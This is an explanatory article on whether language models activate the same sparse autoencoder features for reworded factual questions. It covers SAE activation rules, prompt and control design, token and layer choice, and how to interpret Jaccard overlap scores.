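# Do language models reuse the same sparse features when a factual question is reworded?

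## What would it mean to reuse the same features for a reworded question?

A language model turns a question into long lists of numbers, called activation vectors, and changes them step by step to predict the next word. These numbers have no labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Some features are easy to interpret. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes features in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge, famous people, and countries and cities. Many of them responded to the same concept in several languages.

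If features represent content, two questions that ask for the same fact, such as "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which city is Australia's capital?", should activate mostly the same features. To test whether they do, a researcher must choose which of the model's vectors to read and define when a feature counts as active.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A typical tokenizer would cut the first question into seven tokens, the last being the question mark. The model gives each token a starting vector, called its embedding, and a stack of layers then revises the vector at each position.

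The vector that the layers revise is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each layer reads from this stream and adds its result back. At any depth, the vector is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. Of the two kinds of layer, attention moves information from one token's stream to another's, while the multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately.

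In models that generate text from left to right, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The vector at "Australia" can therefore contain information about the word "capital" in the first question, where "capital" comes earlier, but not in the second, where it comes later. Only the final position has access to the whole question in both cases, so it is the natural place to compare features.

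Both examples end in a question mark, so the vectors at their last token start from the same embedding. Attention then adds the differences between the two sentences layer by layer. Overlap in the first layer or two may reflect little more than shared punctuation.

### How a sparse autoencoder takes a vector apart

The vector is hard to read directly because its individual coordinates tend to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions be almost at right angles. The sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover those directions if the hypothesis holds.

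Call the activation vector $x$, with $n$ numbers in it. The encoder multiplies it by a learned matrix and adds a learned offset:

$$\pi(x) = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}$$

The result is a set of $M$ numbers called pre-activations, one per feature, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. Each pre-activation measures how well the vector matches the pattern that feature detects.

Next comes the sparsity rule, written $\sigma$, which sets most of the scores to zero:

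$$f(x) = \sigma(\pi(x))$$

What survives in $f(x)$ is the activation strength of each feature. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector from the survivors:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, and the full set of features is called the dictionary, which has width $M$. For the Australia question, one might hope for a sum such as "four units of the Australia direction, plus two and a half of the capital-city direction, plus a few others".

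Training reduces the squared error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$ while keeping the number of active features small. These aims conflict, so the rebuilt vector is always an approximation. In the three autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues trained, the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the features could miss up to 35% of it.

This objective has no term for meaning. The autoencoder encodes one vector at a time and is not rewarded for giving two paraphrases the same features. If it does so anyway, this is probably because the language model's vectors for the two wordings have something in common.

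### Three rules for deciding that a feature is "on"

The oldest of the three common rules is the ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero and leaves positive ones alone: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. A feature is on if its pre-activation is above zero. That alone would leave a great many features slightly on, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, point out, so training adds a penalty proportional to the sum of all activation strengths (an L1 penalty):

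$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. Because the penalty grows with the strength of active features as well as their number, it pulls all of them towards zero, including those that should be strong.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) illustrates a related problem with a toy feature. When the feature is absent, its pre-activation is low but sometimes slightly above zero. The ReLU passes these small positive values, which produces false positives. Lowering the encoder's bias removes them, but also makes the feature's activation too small when the feature is present.

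TopK drops the penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keep the $k$ largest scores and set the rest to zero:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

The vector $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a learned offset, and the training loss is the reconstruction error alone. This method gives exact control over how many features are active, but the number is the same for every token, however simple or complicated. Whether a feature is active depends on its rank, so it can turn off because other features now score higher, even if its own score hasn't changed. A variant called BatchTopK relaxes the fixed count. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports experiments with this variant in which the number of active features ranged from one on some samples to more than 80 on others.

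JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced for language-model autoencoders, gives each feature its own cutoff $\theta_i$. Below the cutoff the output is zero, and above it the score passes through unchanged:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\theta_i}(z)=z\,H(z-\theta_i)$$

$H$ is a step function, equal to 1 when its input is positive and 0 when it is negative. The penalty is now $\lambda$ times the number of active features, whatever their strength.

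Training a cutoff is awkward. A tiny change in $\theta_i$ usually changes nothing for a given vector, so ordinary gradient descent gets no signal. The average loss over many vectors does respond, though, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive how:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial\theta_i}=\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[I_i(x)\,\big|\,\pi_i(x)=\theta_i\big]-\lambda\Big)\,p_i(\theta_i)$$

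The term $I_i$ measures how much dropping the feature damages the reconstruction in borderline cases, $\lambda$ is the penalty avoided by dropping it, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how common such cases are. In practice, the training procedure estimates this from vectors whose scores fall in a narrow window around the cutoff. The cutoff stops moving when the damage and the avoided penalty balance. So "on" means, roughly, that the feature improves the reconstruction enough to justify the penalty. It does not mean that a concept is present in the text, and this distinction matters when comparing paraphrases.

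A small invented example shows how much the rule matters. Suppose five features have the same scores under all three rules, with $k=2$ for TopK. (Real autoencoders would each learn their own scores.)

| Invented feature | Score | ReLU | TopK | JumpReLU (cutoff) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 4.0 | on | on | on (1.0) |
| capital cities | 2.5 | on | on | off (2.8) |
| sentence opens with "What" | 0.6 | on | off | on (0.5) |
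| travel | 0.3 | on | off | off (0.5) |
| cricket | −1.0 | off | off | off (0.5) |

ReLU finds four active features. TopK and JumpReLU find two each, and they agree only on Australia.

### The active set and its size

The comparison of wordings needs a list of which features are on. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, defines it for a text $s$ and a layer $\ell$, reading at the final token:

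$$F_\ell(s)=\{\,i : a_i^{(\ell)}(s)>0\,\}$$

Here $a_i^{(\ell)}(s)$ is the activation strength of feature $i$. The active set contains the features with nonzero activation, and L0 is the number of features in it. One way to compare two active sets is Jaccard similarity, the number of features they share divided by the number found in either set.

The definition ignores how strongly a feature activates, so one that barely clears its cutoff counts as much as the strongest one in the set. Karne uses JumpReLU autoencoders, where a feature must at least pass a learned cutoff before it counts. With a plain ReLU, the same definition would count every feature with any activation above zero.

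Whoever trains the autoencoder largely chooses L0, the number of active features. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models with widths from about 16,000 to about a million features and target L0 values between 10 and 150. Karne works with 16,384 features, of which only 10 to 20 are active at a time. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries, the largest of which had about 34 million features, averaged fewer than 300 active features per token. Losing one feature removes about 7% of the set when 15 are active, but only about 0.3% when 300 are.

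McDougall and colleagues call dictionary entries "latents" rather than "features", to distinguish them from the concepts that the model itself may use. "Feature" remains the common term, but their caution is sound, because a dictionary entry is only a candidate for a unit of meaning until someone shows that it is one.

### What the features might follow

One possibility is that the active features depend mainly on the fact being asked about, whatever the wording. Nearly the same features would then be active at the final position of both Australia questions, including features for the country, for capital cities, and perhaps for Canberra. The multilingual features in Claude 3 Sonnet suggest this, as does Karne's finding that an English sentence shares many more features with a Russian paraphrase than with an unrelated Russian sentence.

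Features might instead depend on the phrasing. The first question would then activate features for a "What is" opening and an "of" phrase, while the second would activate features for "Which city" and a possessive. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) gives reason to take this possibility seriously. It tested features that appeared to track reasoning and found that the vast majority responded to particular tokens or short stretches of context.

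A third question, "What is the capital of Canada?", distinguishes between the two accounts because it has the same wording as the first Australia question, apart from the country, but is about a different fact. The first Australia question should share more features with the second Australia question if features depend on the fact, and more with the Canada question if they depend on the phrasing.

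The Australia pair is an easy case, however, because both wordings contain "Australia" and "capital". Features that respond only to those words would be active for both, so some overlap is likely even if no feature tracks the question's meaning. "Which city is the seat of Australia's federal government?" would be a harder test, since the answer is still Canberra but the question doesn't contain the word "capital".

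The remaining possibility is that some features follow the question's wording and others its meaning, in proportions that change from layer to layer. Before looking at the evidence, this seems the most plausible option, because layers do different jobs. In Gemma-3-27B, Karne found that the overlap between an English sentence and its English paraphrase stays roughly constant across layers, while the overlap between English and a Russian paraphrase peaks in the lower-middle layers and then declines. Those texts were ordinary sentences from news, children's and travel writing, so factual questions may behave differently.

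For the Australia pair, a mixture would mean a shared core of features in the middle layers, plus a few extra features for each wording. The last layers are harder to predict because they prepare the next token. A chat model might begin its reply to the first question with "The capital" and its reply to the second with "Canberra", so the late features could differ even though both replies give the same fact.

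### Same answer, same vector, same active set

These three are distinct. Two identical vectors at a given layer have identical active sets, because the autoencoder is a fixed function. But two vectors with the same active set can differ in the strengths of their features, or in the part that the autoencoder does not reconstruct. Near-identical vectors can also have different active sets. In the invented table, the capital-cities feature scores 2.5, below the JumpReLU cutoff of 2.8, and a rewording that raised the score to 2.9 would switch the feature on.

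Two wordings of a question can produce an identical vector at the final position of a middle layer and still get different answers, because later layers can also draw on the other positions. Getting the same answer is weak evidence that the vectors were the same, since very many different vectors lead to an answer such as "Canberra".

Systematic research on rewording began with models' answers. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, a collection of 328 sentence templates for 38 relations such as "born in" or "capital of". The templates for each relation are paraphrases of each other. The researchers filled in a subject, left a blank for the object, and checked whether a model completed each pair of paraphrases with the same word. They tested BERT and related models, which fill gaps in text and do not hold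 conversations.

The most consistent model, BERT-large, gave matching completions for 61.1% of the pairs on average, even though it could choose only from a list of suitable candidates. Consistency varied widely by relation, with 92% for "capital of" and 44% for "owned by". Consistent answers can also be wrong. BERT-large named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger under three different wordings, and a baseline that always gave the most common object for a relation was perfectly consistent but correct only 23.1% of the time.

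*Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) later extended the test to other languages, and *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) used an improved version of the data. The problem persists in models newer than BERT. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) report that a small medical model flipped its yes/no answers in 14.6% of cases on a set of 158 questions.

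Elazar and colleagues also plotted BERT-large's last-layer vectors at the blank in two dimensions for the capital relation, where the model's answers were highly consistent. Most of the vectors grouped by template. If they had mainly encoded knowledge, vectors for the same country should have grouped together. A clustering analysis across relations showed the same pattern, and for all but one of the models, the strength of the grouping had almost no correlation with how consistent the answers were.

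So in the relation used in the Australia example, the answers mostly agreed while the vectors mostly grouped by wording. Elazar and colleagues concluded that only a subset of the representation explains the model's behaviour, but their method could not identify that subset. They hypothesised, but did not test, that distances between whole vectors largely reflect things that do not matter for the answer. An active set at least breaks the vector into parts that we can check individually.

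## How should the prompts be built and the features read?

### Writing the rewordings and checking them

A large experiment needs hundreds of reworded questions, so in practice a language model has to write them. The prompt should mostly list what the model must not do. The prompt in *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) forbids adding conditions, changing names, dates or numbers, or altering what the question asks. The models may change word order, sentence structure and style.

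The generator can fail by changing the question's meaning, which lowers feature overlap for the wrong reason, or by returning a near copy, which inflates it. Yu and colleagues compared several generators on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Qwen3-4B preserved the meaning 98% of the time, according to a judge model, but its diversity score was only 0.40. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.90 on diversity but preserved the meaning only 65% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, scored well on both (96% and 0.88) using only a prompt.

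Their own generator is a poor choice for a study of ordinary rewording. They trained it to find paraphrases that make a model answer wrongly, and such paraphrases probably also produce unusual activations.

Researchers usually filter paraphrases first by embedding similarity. A separate encoder turns each question into a vector, and the researcher keeps pairs whose vectors have a high cosine similarity, for example at least 0.80. This removes badly wrong paraphrases with little effort, but it is much worse at catching small changes that alter the meaning, since the encoder probably gives "the capital of Austria" and "the capital of Australia" very similar vectors. In Karne's study, native speakers corrected 12 of 300 English paraphrases that had passed such a filter, 11 of them because the meaning was wrong.

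People have to read the pairs, or at least a sample of them. Yu and colleagues had at least three graduate students judge each of 500 pairs, built from 100 questions. By majority vote, 83% of single paraphrases kept the original question's intent, while three judge models gave figures between 84% and 87% on the full set. About one paraphrase in six therefore changed the question's intent, although these came from the generator trained to produce troublesome paraphrases.

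Even careful readers can miss a change in meaning if spotting it takes knowledge of the world. The questions "What is the capital of X?" and "Which city is the seat of government of X?" have the same answer for Australia, Canberra, but different answers for the Netherlands, where the capital is Amsterdam and the government sits in The Hague. A reader who sees only the Australian pair may well accept the second question as a rewording of the first, and a researcher who then reuses both for fifty countries will have some pairs with different answers.

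Researchers can check each pair of frames by filling them with several other countries and looking up both answers, because true paraphrases should give the same answer as each other for each country. They can also ask the human judges to write down the answers as well as their verdict on meaning. The Australian pair can stay in the experiment under its own label, as two questions with the same answer and slightly different content. If a feature for "capital city" is inactive on the seat-of-government version, that may be correct behaviour.

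It also makes sense to leave out facts that change, because a rewording that drops a word like "current" may change the question, and the reference answer may be out of date. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) restricted their 2,000 questions to facts that do not depend on the date, which excludes "Who is the current Prime Minister?".

### The control prompts

Even if the paraphrases are good, finding that two wordings of the Australia question share many more features than two unrelated questions do would fit almost every account of what the features respond to. The two wordings share the words "Australia" and "capital", a question format, and an answer, so the control prompts need to vary these one at a time.

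The table compares five prompts with "What is the capital of Australia?". Each of the last four columns gives the overlap to expect if features depended only on the item in the column heading. "Low" means close to the overlap for an unrelated question.

| Control | Prompt | Fact | Phrasing | Country | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same fact, reworded | Which city is Australia's capital? | high | low | high | high |
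| Same wording, other country | What is the capital of Canada? | medium | high | low | low |
| Same country, other relation | What is the currency of Australia? | medium | high | high | low |
| Same answer, other question | Which city surrounds Lake Burley Griffin? | low | low | low | high |
| Unrelated question | Who wrote the novel *Middlemarch*? | low | low | low | low |

The "medium" entries depend on the assumption that the model represents a fact with separate features for the country and the relation, so that changing one leaves the other in place. If the model had a single feature for "capital of Australia", those entries would be low. The lake question is also an imperfect comparison, because a model that has learned about the lake may activate features for Australia while producing the answer, Canberra.

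The Canada question is the essential control. In his study of ordinary sentences, Karne compared paraphrases with the ceiling of 1.0 that identical texts would reach, reasoning that two texts cannot have the same wording and different meanings. That is true of whole sentences from a news article, but two factual questions can have almost the same wording and ask about different facts, since swapping the country is enough to change the fact.

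A sixth prompt makes the comparison sharper: "Which city is Canada's capital?". It differs from the original in both wording and country, so it supplies a common baseline for two effects. With $J$ for the Jaccard similarity to the original question:

$$E_{\text{fact}} = J(\text{reworded, same country}) - J(\text{reworded, other country})$$

$$E_{\text{wording}} = J(\text{same wording, other country}) - J(\text{reworded, other country})$$

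Paraphrases can overlap much more than unrelated questions even when wording affects the features more than the fact does. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the original Australia question has an overlap of 0.60 with its reworded version and 0.15 with an unrelated question. If its overlap with the Canada question is 0.70 in the same wording and 0.45 when reworded, keeping the country adds 0.15 (0.60 − 0.45) and keeping the wording adds 0.25 (0.70 − 0.45), so wording matters more. If the Canada scores are instead 0.40 and 0.30, keeping the country adds 0.30 and keeping the wording adds 0.10, so the country matters more, although the paraphrase score is still 0.60.

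This comparison is somewhat biased against the fact, though, because going from Australia to Canada replaces one word, while a rewording may replace or move nearly all of them. Including both light and heavy rewordings, and recording how many words each pair shares, would help check whether the result depends on that number.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is a good model for building such prompts, although it concerns subject-verb agreement and not facts. Its 32,000 prompts come from ten sentence templates filled with 40 subject words and 20 distractor words, in singular and plural. The correct verb depends only on the subject. The researchers kept only examples of equal token length with corresponding words at the same positions. For country questions, this would mean choosing names that the tokenizer splits into the same number of tokens. The rewordings can't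 be matched this way, which is another reason to record their length.

### Which token to read

The default is to read features at the final token, because only by then has the model processed the whole question. But rewording often changes the final token. Without question marks, "What is the capital of Australia" ends with the country and "Which city is Australia's capital" ends with the relation. "Name the capital of Australia." ends with a full stop. Sets of active features read at different tokens will differ for reasons that have little to do with the fact.

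One remedy is to add the same ending, such as "Answer:", to every prompt and read the features at the colon. Like a shared question mark, this ensures that every prompt is read at the same token, and it is also the point where the model must produce the answer. The drawback is that the ending adds features of its own, such as those for a colon, a question-and-answer format, and the expectation of a short reply. These will be active for every prompt and raise the overlap of every pair, including the unrelated ones. In a TopK autoencoder, they can also displace features for the content.

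All the controls therefore need the same ending as the main pair. A further check is to run many unrelated questions with that ending, list the features active on nearly all of them, and report the overlap with and without those features. If the conclusion changes when "Answer:" is replaced with "The answer is", it depended partly on the ending.

Chat models already use a template that gives every prompt the same ending. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the assistant persona, reads features at the five tokens that separate the user's turn from the reply in Google's Gemma models: a marker that ends the turn, a newline, a marker that opens the next turn, the word "model" and another newline. The last newline comes right before the first word of the reply and has the same advantage and drawback as the colon.

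Reading the features at the subject, "Australia", is another way to avoid a changing last word. But because both wordings share this word, its embedding alone will make many features agree, and in the second wording "capital" comes after it. Reading here is a reasonable way to test whether the model identifies the same country under both wordings, but a poor way to test whether it has combined the country with the relation.

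Features can also be pooled over all tokens instead of read from one. According to *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), averaging weights every token equally and so dilutes a signal that appears on only a few, while taking the maximum preserves that signal but is more sensitive to outliers. In the paper's tests on company-related text, the final token worked best for environmental content and the maximum worked best for social and governance content.

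For active sets, taking the maximum means counting a feature if it is active anywhere in the question. This works badly here because it inflates overlap even between unrelated questions. Many models put a fixed start marker before the text, and since nothing precedes it, its vector is identical in every prompt, so all its features would count as shared. Common words such as "the" and "of" add more. Karne found that overlap under this kind of pooling rose close to 1.0 in all conditions, and that only the final token separated the conditions cleanly from their baselines.

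*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) uses a gentler version, which keeps only the strongest few features at each token and then sums their activations across tokens. This removes many weak features, but a longer rewording still has more chances to activate new ones.

The order of encoding and averaging also matters. For standard autoencoders, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, encode each token first and then average the feature activations. Their new autoencoders instead encode an average of the model's vectors, but they were trained on such averages. If an autoencoder trained only on single tokens were given an averaged vector, it would be unclear what the active features meant.

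The researcher should use the same token position throughout, whichever one is chosen. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) estimated directions for several concepts at the last token, then scored every token with them and kept the highest score. This did worse than scoring only the last token in all six cases. For truthfulness, the loss was up to 0.10 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The directions came from probes (simple classifiers trained on activations), not autoencoder features, and the experiment did not test directions estimated over all tokens. The result still suggests that features selected at the colon should not be looked for at "Australia".

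### Layer, width and threshold

A middle layer is probably the best single layer to start with. For each layer of Gemma-3-4B, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* measured how much of a feature's total activation came from its 30 most activating tokens. The share was lower in the middle layers than at either end, so features there depended less on particular words. The texts were mathematics problems with worked solutions, and the share might be lowest at a different depth for factual questions.

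Analyzing every layer takes little more compute than analyzing one, and a curve over all layers is more informative than a single number. A researcher who wants to report one layer should choose it on a separate set of questions, to avoid picking the layer with the most pleasing result afterwards. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* goes further and uses different templates and different words for selecting features and testing them, so that a feature tied to one template cannot pass both stages.

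A wider dictionary can reduce feature overlap without any change in the language model. It can divide one broad feature into several narrow ones, and two wordings that shared the broad feature may then activate different narrow ones. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) argues that the rarer features gained from greater width are useful only if they are stable enough to interpret, and uses paraphrases to test their stability. The comparison therefore needs at least two widths, with sparsity matched as closely as the available autoencoders allow.

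The simplest threshold, and the easiest to reproduce, is "activation above zero", but it treats borderline features the same as strongly active ones. At one middle layer of Gemma-3-27B, Karne found that about 12% of active features were within 10% of their cutoff. Repeating the analysis with a stricter cutoff shows how much of the difference between wordings comes from such features. A researcher interested in individual features can require a larger drop before counting one as switched off by a paraphrase. The reasoning-features study required the feature's activation to fall below 5% of its highest value on the original texts.

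### How a word can pass for a meaning

That study is the best available warning about what these choices can hide. Earlier work had looked for "reasoning features" by comparing text with and without step-by-step reasoning and keeping the features that responded more to the text with reasoning. But reasoning text is full of words such as "wait" and "let", so this method would also keep a feature that responds only to the word "wait".

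The researchers first repeated this selection in 22 configurations of model, layer and dataset. They took 1,000 passages of 64 tokens from each source, recorded the highest activation of every feature on each passage, and ranked features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values. They kept the top 100 features as candidates.

As a control, they found the words and short phrases that most activated each candidate feature and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text that contained no reasoning. They tried several methods, including putting three words at the start, scattering them, replacing existing words, and adding words together with their usual context. Between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded, depending on the configuration.

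That range favours the sceptical reading because it counts effects as small as $d = 0.2$ and takes the strongest result from all the insertion methods. In the 14 main configurations, the share with a large effect ($d$ of at least 0.8) ranged from 23% to 66%. So tokens explain much of what looked like reasoning, but how much depends heavily on the threshold chosen for $d$.

Features that did not respond to inserted words went through a second test. Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each feature might be detecting, then wrote non-reasoning text that should activate it and paraphrases of real reasoning that should not. It had up to ten rounds per feature. None of the 248 features tested this way met the researchers' criteria for a reasoning feature. This shows that a deliberate search can find paraphrases that keep the meaning but stop a feature from activating. The test did not measure how often an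 ordinary paraphrase would do this. The researchers also acknowledge that reasoning might be spread over many features, which a test of single features would miss.

They also offer a reason to expect this result. Model the activation vector as a cue plus everything else:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The cue, such as the word "wait", always lies along one direction $v_1$. The remainder $g$ varies with how the author expresses the reasoning, and its strength is spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. If the dictionary is perfect, with one feature per direction, an L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$ reduces every coefficient by $\lambda/2$ and sets any coefficient smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero.

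Take $a=b=1$, $\lambda=0.4$ and 100 other directions. The cue keeps 0.8 of its strength. Each of the other coefficients has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{100}=0.1$, and the penalty removes everything below 0.2, so about 95% of them vanish. The paper's theorem caps the surviving energy of the whole remainder at roughly 5% in this case. Real autoencoders are more complicated, and the model is meant as motivation, not proof, but it describes a plausible way for a sparse code to keep the word and lose most of the accompanying meaning.

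Wang and colleagues use two tests to separate a cue word from its meaning, and both should transfer well to factual questions. One expresses backtracking without the cue word "wait", as in "The route is blocked; let's return and try another". The other uses "wait" where there is no backtracking, as in "Please wait by the entrance". With the cue words removed, two standard kinds of autoencoder detected under 5% of backtracking, while one trained on averages over longer passages detected 66%. In the Australia example, the cue word could be "capital".

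For factual questions, the seat-of-government wording is about the same fact but avoids the word "capital". The question "How much capital must banks in Australia hold?" contains both "capital" and "Australia" but has nothing to do with Canberra. If the banking question also activates a feature that the two original wordings share, that feature is poor evidence of a shared fact.

It is also possible to screen features before comparing any prompts. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) looks at the 20 tokens that activate a feature most and asks, among other things, what fraction are the same word and how far the strongest activation, $v_1$, exceeds the second, $v_2$:

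$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}$$

Its combined criteria flag 1.48% of features in GPT-2 Small. In the *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) experiments on the same model, single tokens could activate 76% of features. The two figures are compatible because a feature that one word can activate may also respond to many other things. A strict screen will therefore remove the most obvious word detectors but leave many features that a single word can activate, so the control prompts are still needed.

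### Counting questions and sorting them by answer

Suppose there are 200 questions with five rewordings each. That makes 1,000 pairs, but not 1,000 independent observations, because the five pairs for one question all contain the same original. If that original happens to have an unusual active set, all five scores move together. With $m$ pairs per question and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the variance of the average is larger than for independent pairs by a factor of

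$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With five pairs and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the 1,000 pairs carry about as much information as 333 independent ones.

A bootstrap that resamples whole questions accounts for the dependence between pairs from the same question. Each repetition involves drawing 200 questions at random with replacement, keeping all the pairs for each one drawn, and computing the average. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages gives the interval. Karne applied the same idea to features instead of questions and reports that resampling individual pairs produced narrower intervals, which usually means they overstate the precision. The difference between the fact effect and the wording effect should be computed within each question before resampling. If all 200 questions are about capitals, the interval does not apply to questions about currencies or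 birthplaces, no matter how many countries are included.

Last, the researcher needs to know which questions the model can answer. If it cannot name the capital, there may be no stored fact for the two wordings to share, and low overlap would be weak evidence about how it represents facts. This can affect most of the data. In tests by Yu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, which has publicly available autoencoders, answered only 25% of the SimpleQuestions benchmark correctly.

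They counted errors after rewording only for questions that the model had first answered correctly, and they switched off random sampling so that only the new wording could change the answer. Llama-3.1-8B answered 35% of those questions wrongly after one rewording from their adversarial generator, so a correct first answer is a weak sign of secure knowledge. Xu and colleagues used a stricter test, sampling 30 answers to each question. On 995 questions that one model got right all 30 times, misleading context cut its accuracy to 34%. This tested interference rather than rewording, but it shows that repeated agreement on a single prompt guarantees little.

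A feature comparison should check the model's answer under both wordings and report results separately for four groups: right both times, right only on the original, right only on the rewording, and wrong both times. Keeping only the first group would remove the cases in which a change of features might have changed the answer. Pooling all four would mix questions about facts the model has learned with questions about facts it hasn't.

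## What does a Jaccard score tell you, and what does it miss?

Once each question has its list of active features, the comparison comes down to counting. If $A$ is the active set for the original wording and $B$ the set for the paraphrase, Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared features by the number found in either set:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The score is 0 when the sets have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical.

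Suppose each wording of a question activates 20 features, and 14 of them are the same. Each set then has 6 features of its own, so the union contains 14 + 6 + 6 = 26 features and the Jaccard score is 14/26, or 0.54. However, 70% of the features active on the original wording are still active on the paraphrase. The score is lower than 0.70 because each replacement counts as two mismatches, the feature that dropped out and the one that took its place.

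### Converting the score into retention

When both sets contain $n$ features and the paraphrase retains a share $r$ of them, the sets have $rn$ features in common and their union has $2n-rn$. Dividing one by the other removes $n$:

$$J=\frac{r}{2-r}\qquad\text{and so}\qquad r=\frac{2J}{1+J}$$

| Jaccard similarity | Retention, for sets of equal size |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 95% |
| 0.63 | 77% |
| 0.50 | 67% |
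| 0.39 | 56% |
| 0.13 | 23% |

Three of these values are Karne's averages for ordinary sentences: 0.63 for an English sentence and its English paraphrase, 0.39 for an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, and 0.13 for an English sentence and an unrelated Russian one.

The Jaccard score does not change linearly with retention. Going from 100% retention to 90% lowers the score by 0.18, while going from 10% to zero lowers it by only 0.05. The score is also coarse when the sets are small. With 20 features in each set, sharing 15 instead of 14 raises the score from 0.54 to 0.60, so a single pair of questions provides little evidence. With 300 features in each set, one extra shared feature raises a score in that range by about 0.004.

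Converting an average Jaccard score to retention can overstate the average retention. If half the pairs score 0.90 and half score 0.36, the mean is 0.63, which converts to 77%, but converting each score first and then averaging gives 74%. It is safer to compute retention for each pair and then average. When the two sets differ in size, $2J/(1+J)$ gives the Dice coefficient instead of retention. The Dice coefficient is the number of shared features divided by the average size of the two sets.

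### What unrelated questions score

Suppose two texts each activated 22 features picked at random from a dictionary of 16,384, which are roughly the numbers at one middle layer in Karne's study. On average they would share 22 × 22 / 16,384, or about 0.03 of a feature, which gives a score of about 0.0007. Almost any result looks impressive compared with that, even the 0.13 that Karne found for unrelated sentences in different languages, which is nearly 200 times as high. Two unrelated English questions would probably score higher than 0.13.

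The random calculation fails because it assumes that all features fire equally often. Write $p_i$ for the share of texts on which feature $i$ is active. Two texts chosen independently then have $\sum p_i^2$ features in common on average, and each has $\sum p_i$ active features, so the chance score is roughly

$$J_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{2\sum_i p_i-\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Squaring gives common features more weight. If five features fire on every text and the other 17 in each text are picked at random, two texts share about 5.02 features out of a union of 39, and the score is 0.13. So five features that are always on would be enough to produce Karne's baseline. A few dozen features that each fire on a third or half of all texts could also produce it.

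Some features are active on almost all text. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, used a dictionary of 131,072 features for Google's Gemma-2-9B to match equivalent items across databases, programming languages and formal mathematics. One feature was active on 99% of the tokens in the Pile, a large public text collection. Its automatic label, "mathematical or programming notation", can hardly be right for a feature that fires so widely. Before any correction, this feature was among the five largest contributors to the similarity of the two items in 99% of the correct matches they analysed.

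Sun and Stolfo (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, give reasons not to delete these frequently active features as noise. When they removed the directions that the features reconstruct and retrained the autoencoder, it formed fewer new features of this kind, which suggests that they come from the language model and not from an accident of training. Some carry real information, such as a token's position or part of speech, but two questions can easily share these whatever they are about. The features' role also changes with depth, from structure in early layers to meaning in the middle layers and the upcoming output in the final ones, so a baseline measured at one layer cannot be used for another.

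The chance level therefore has to come from measurement. The simplest baseline is the average score between real, unrelated questions of similar length, read at the same layer and token as the paraphrases. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), which compares sets of active neurons in small networks, reports the "Jaccard gap":

$$J_{\text{gap}}=J_{\text{within}}-J_{\text{between}}$$

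Each term in the difference is an average over 8,192 sampled pairs. For reworded questions, "within" would mean two wordings of one question and "between" would mean wordings of different questions. Both averages should be reported alongside the difference, because very different scores can produce the same gap. A within score of 0.60 and a between score of 0.40 differ by 0.20, as do scores of 0.25 and 0.05, but in the first case unrelated questions already share more than half their features.

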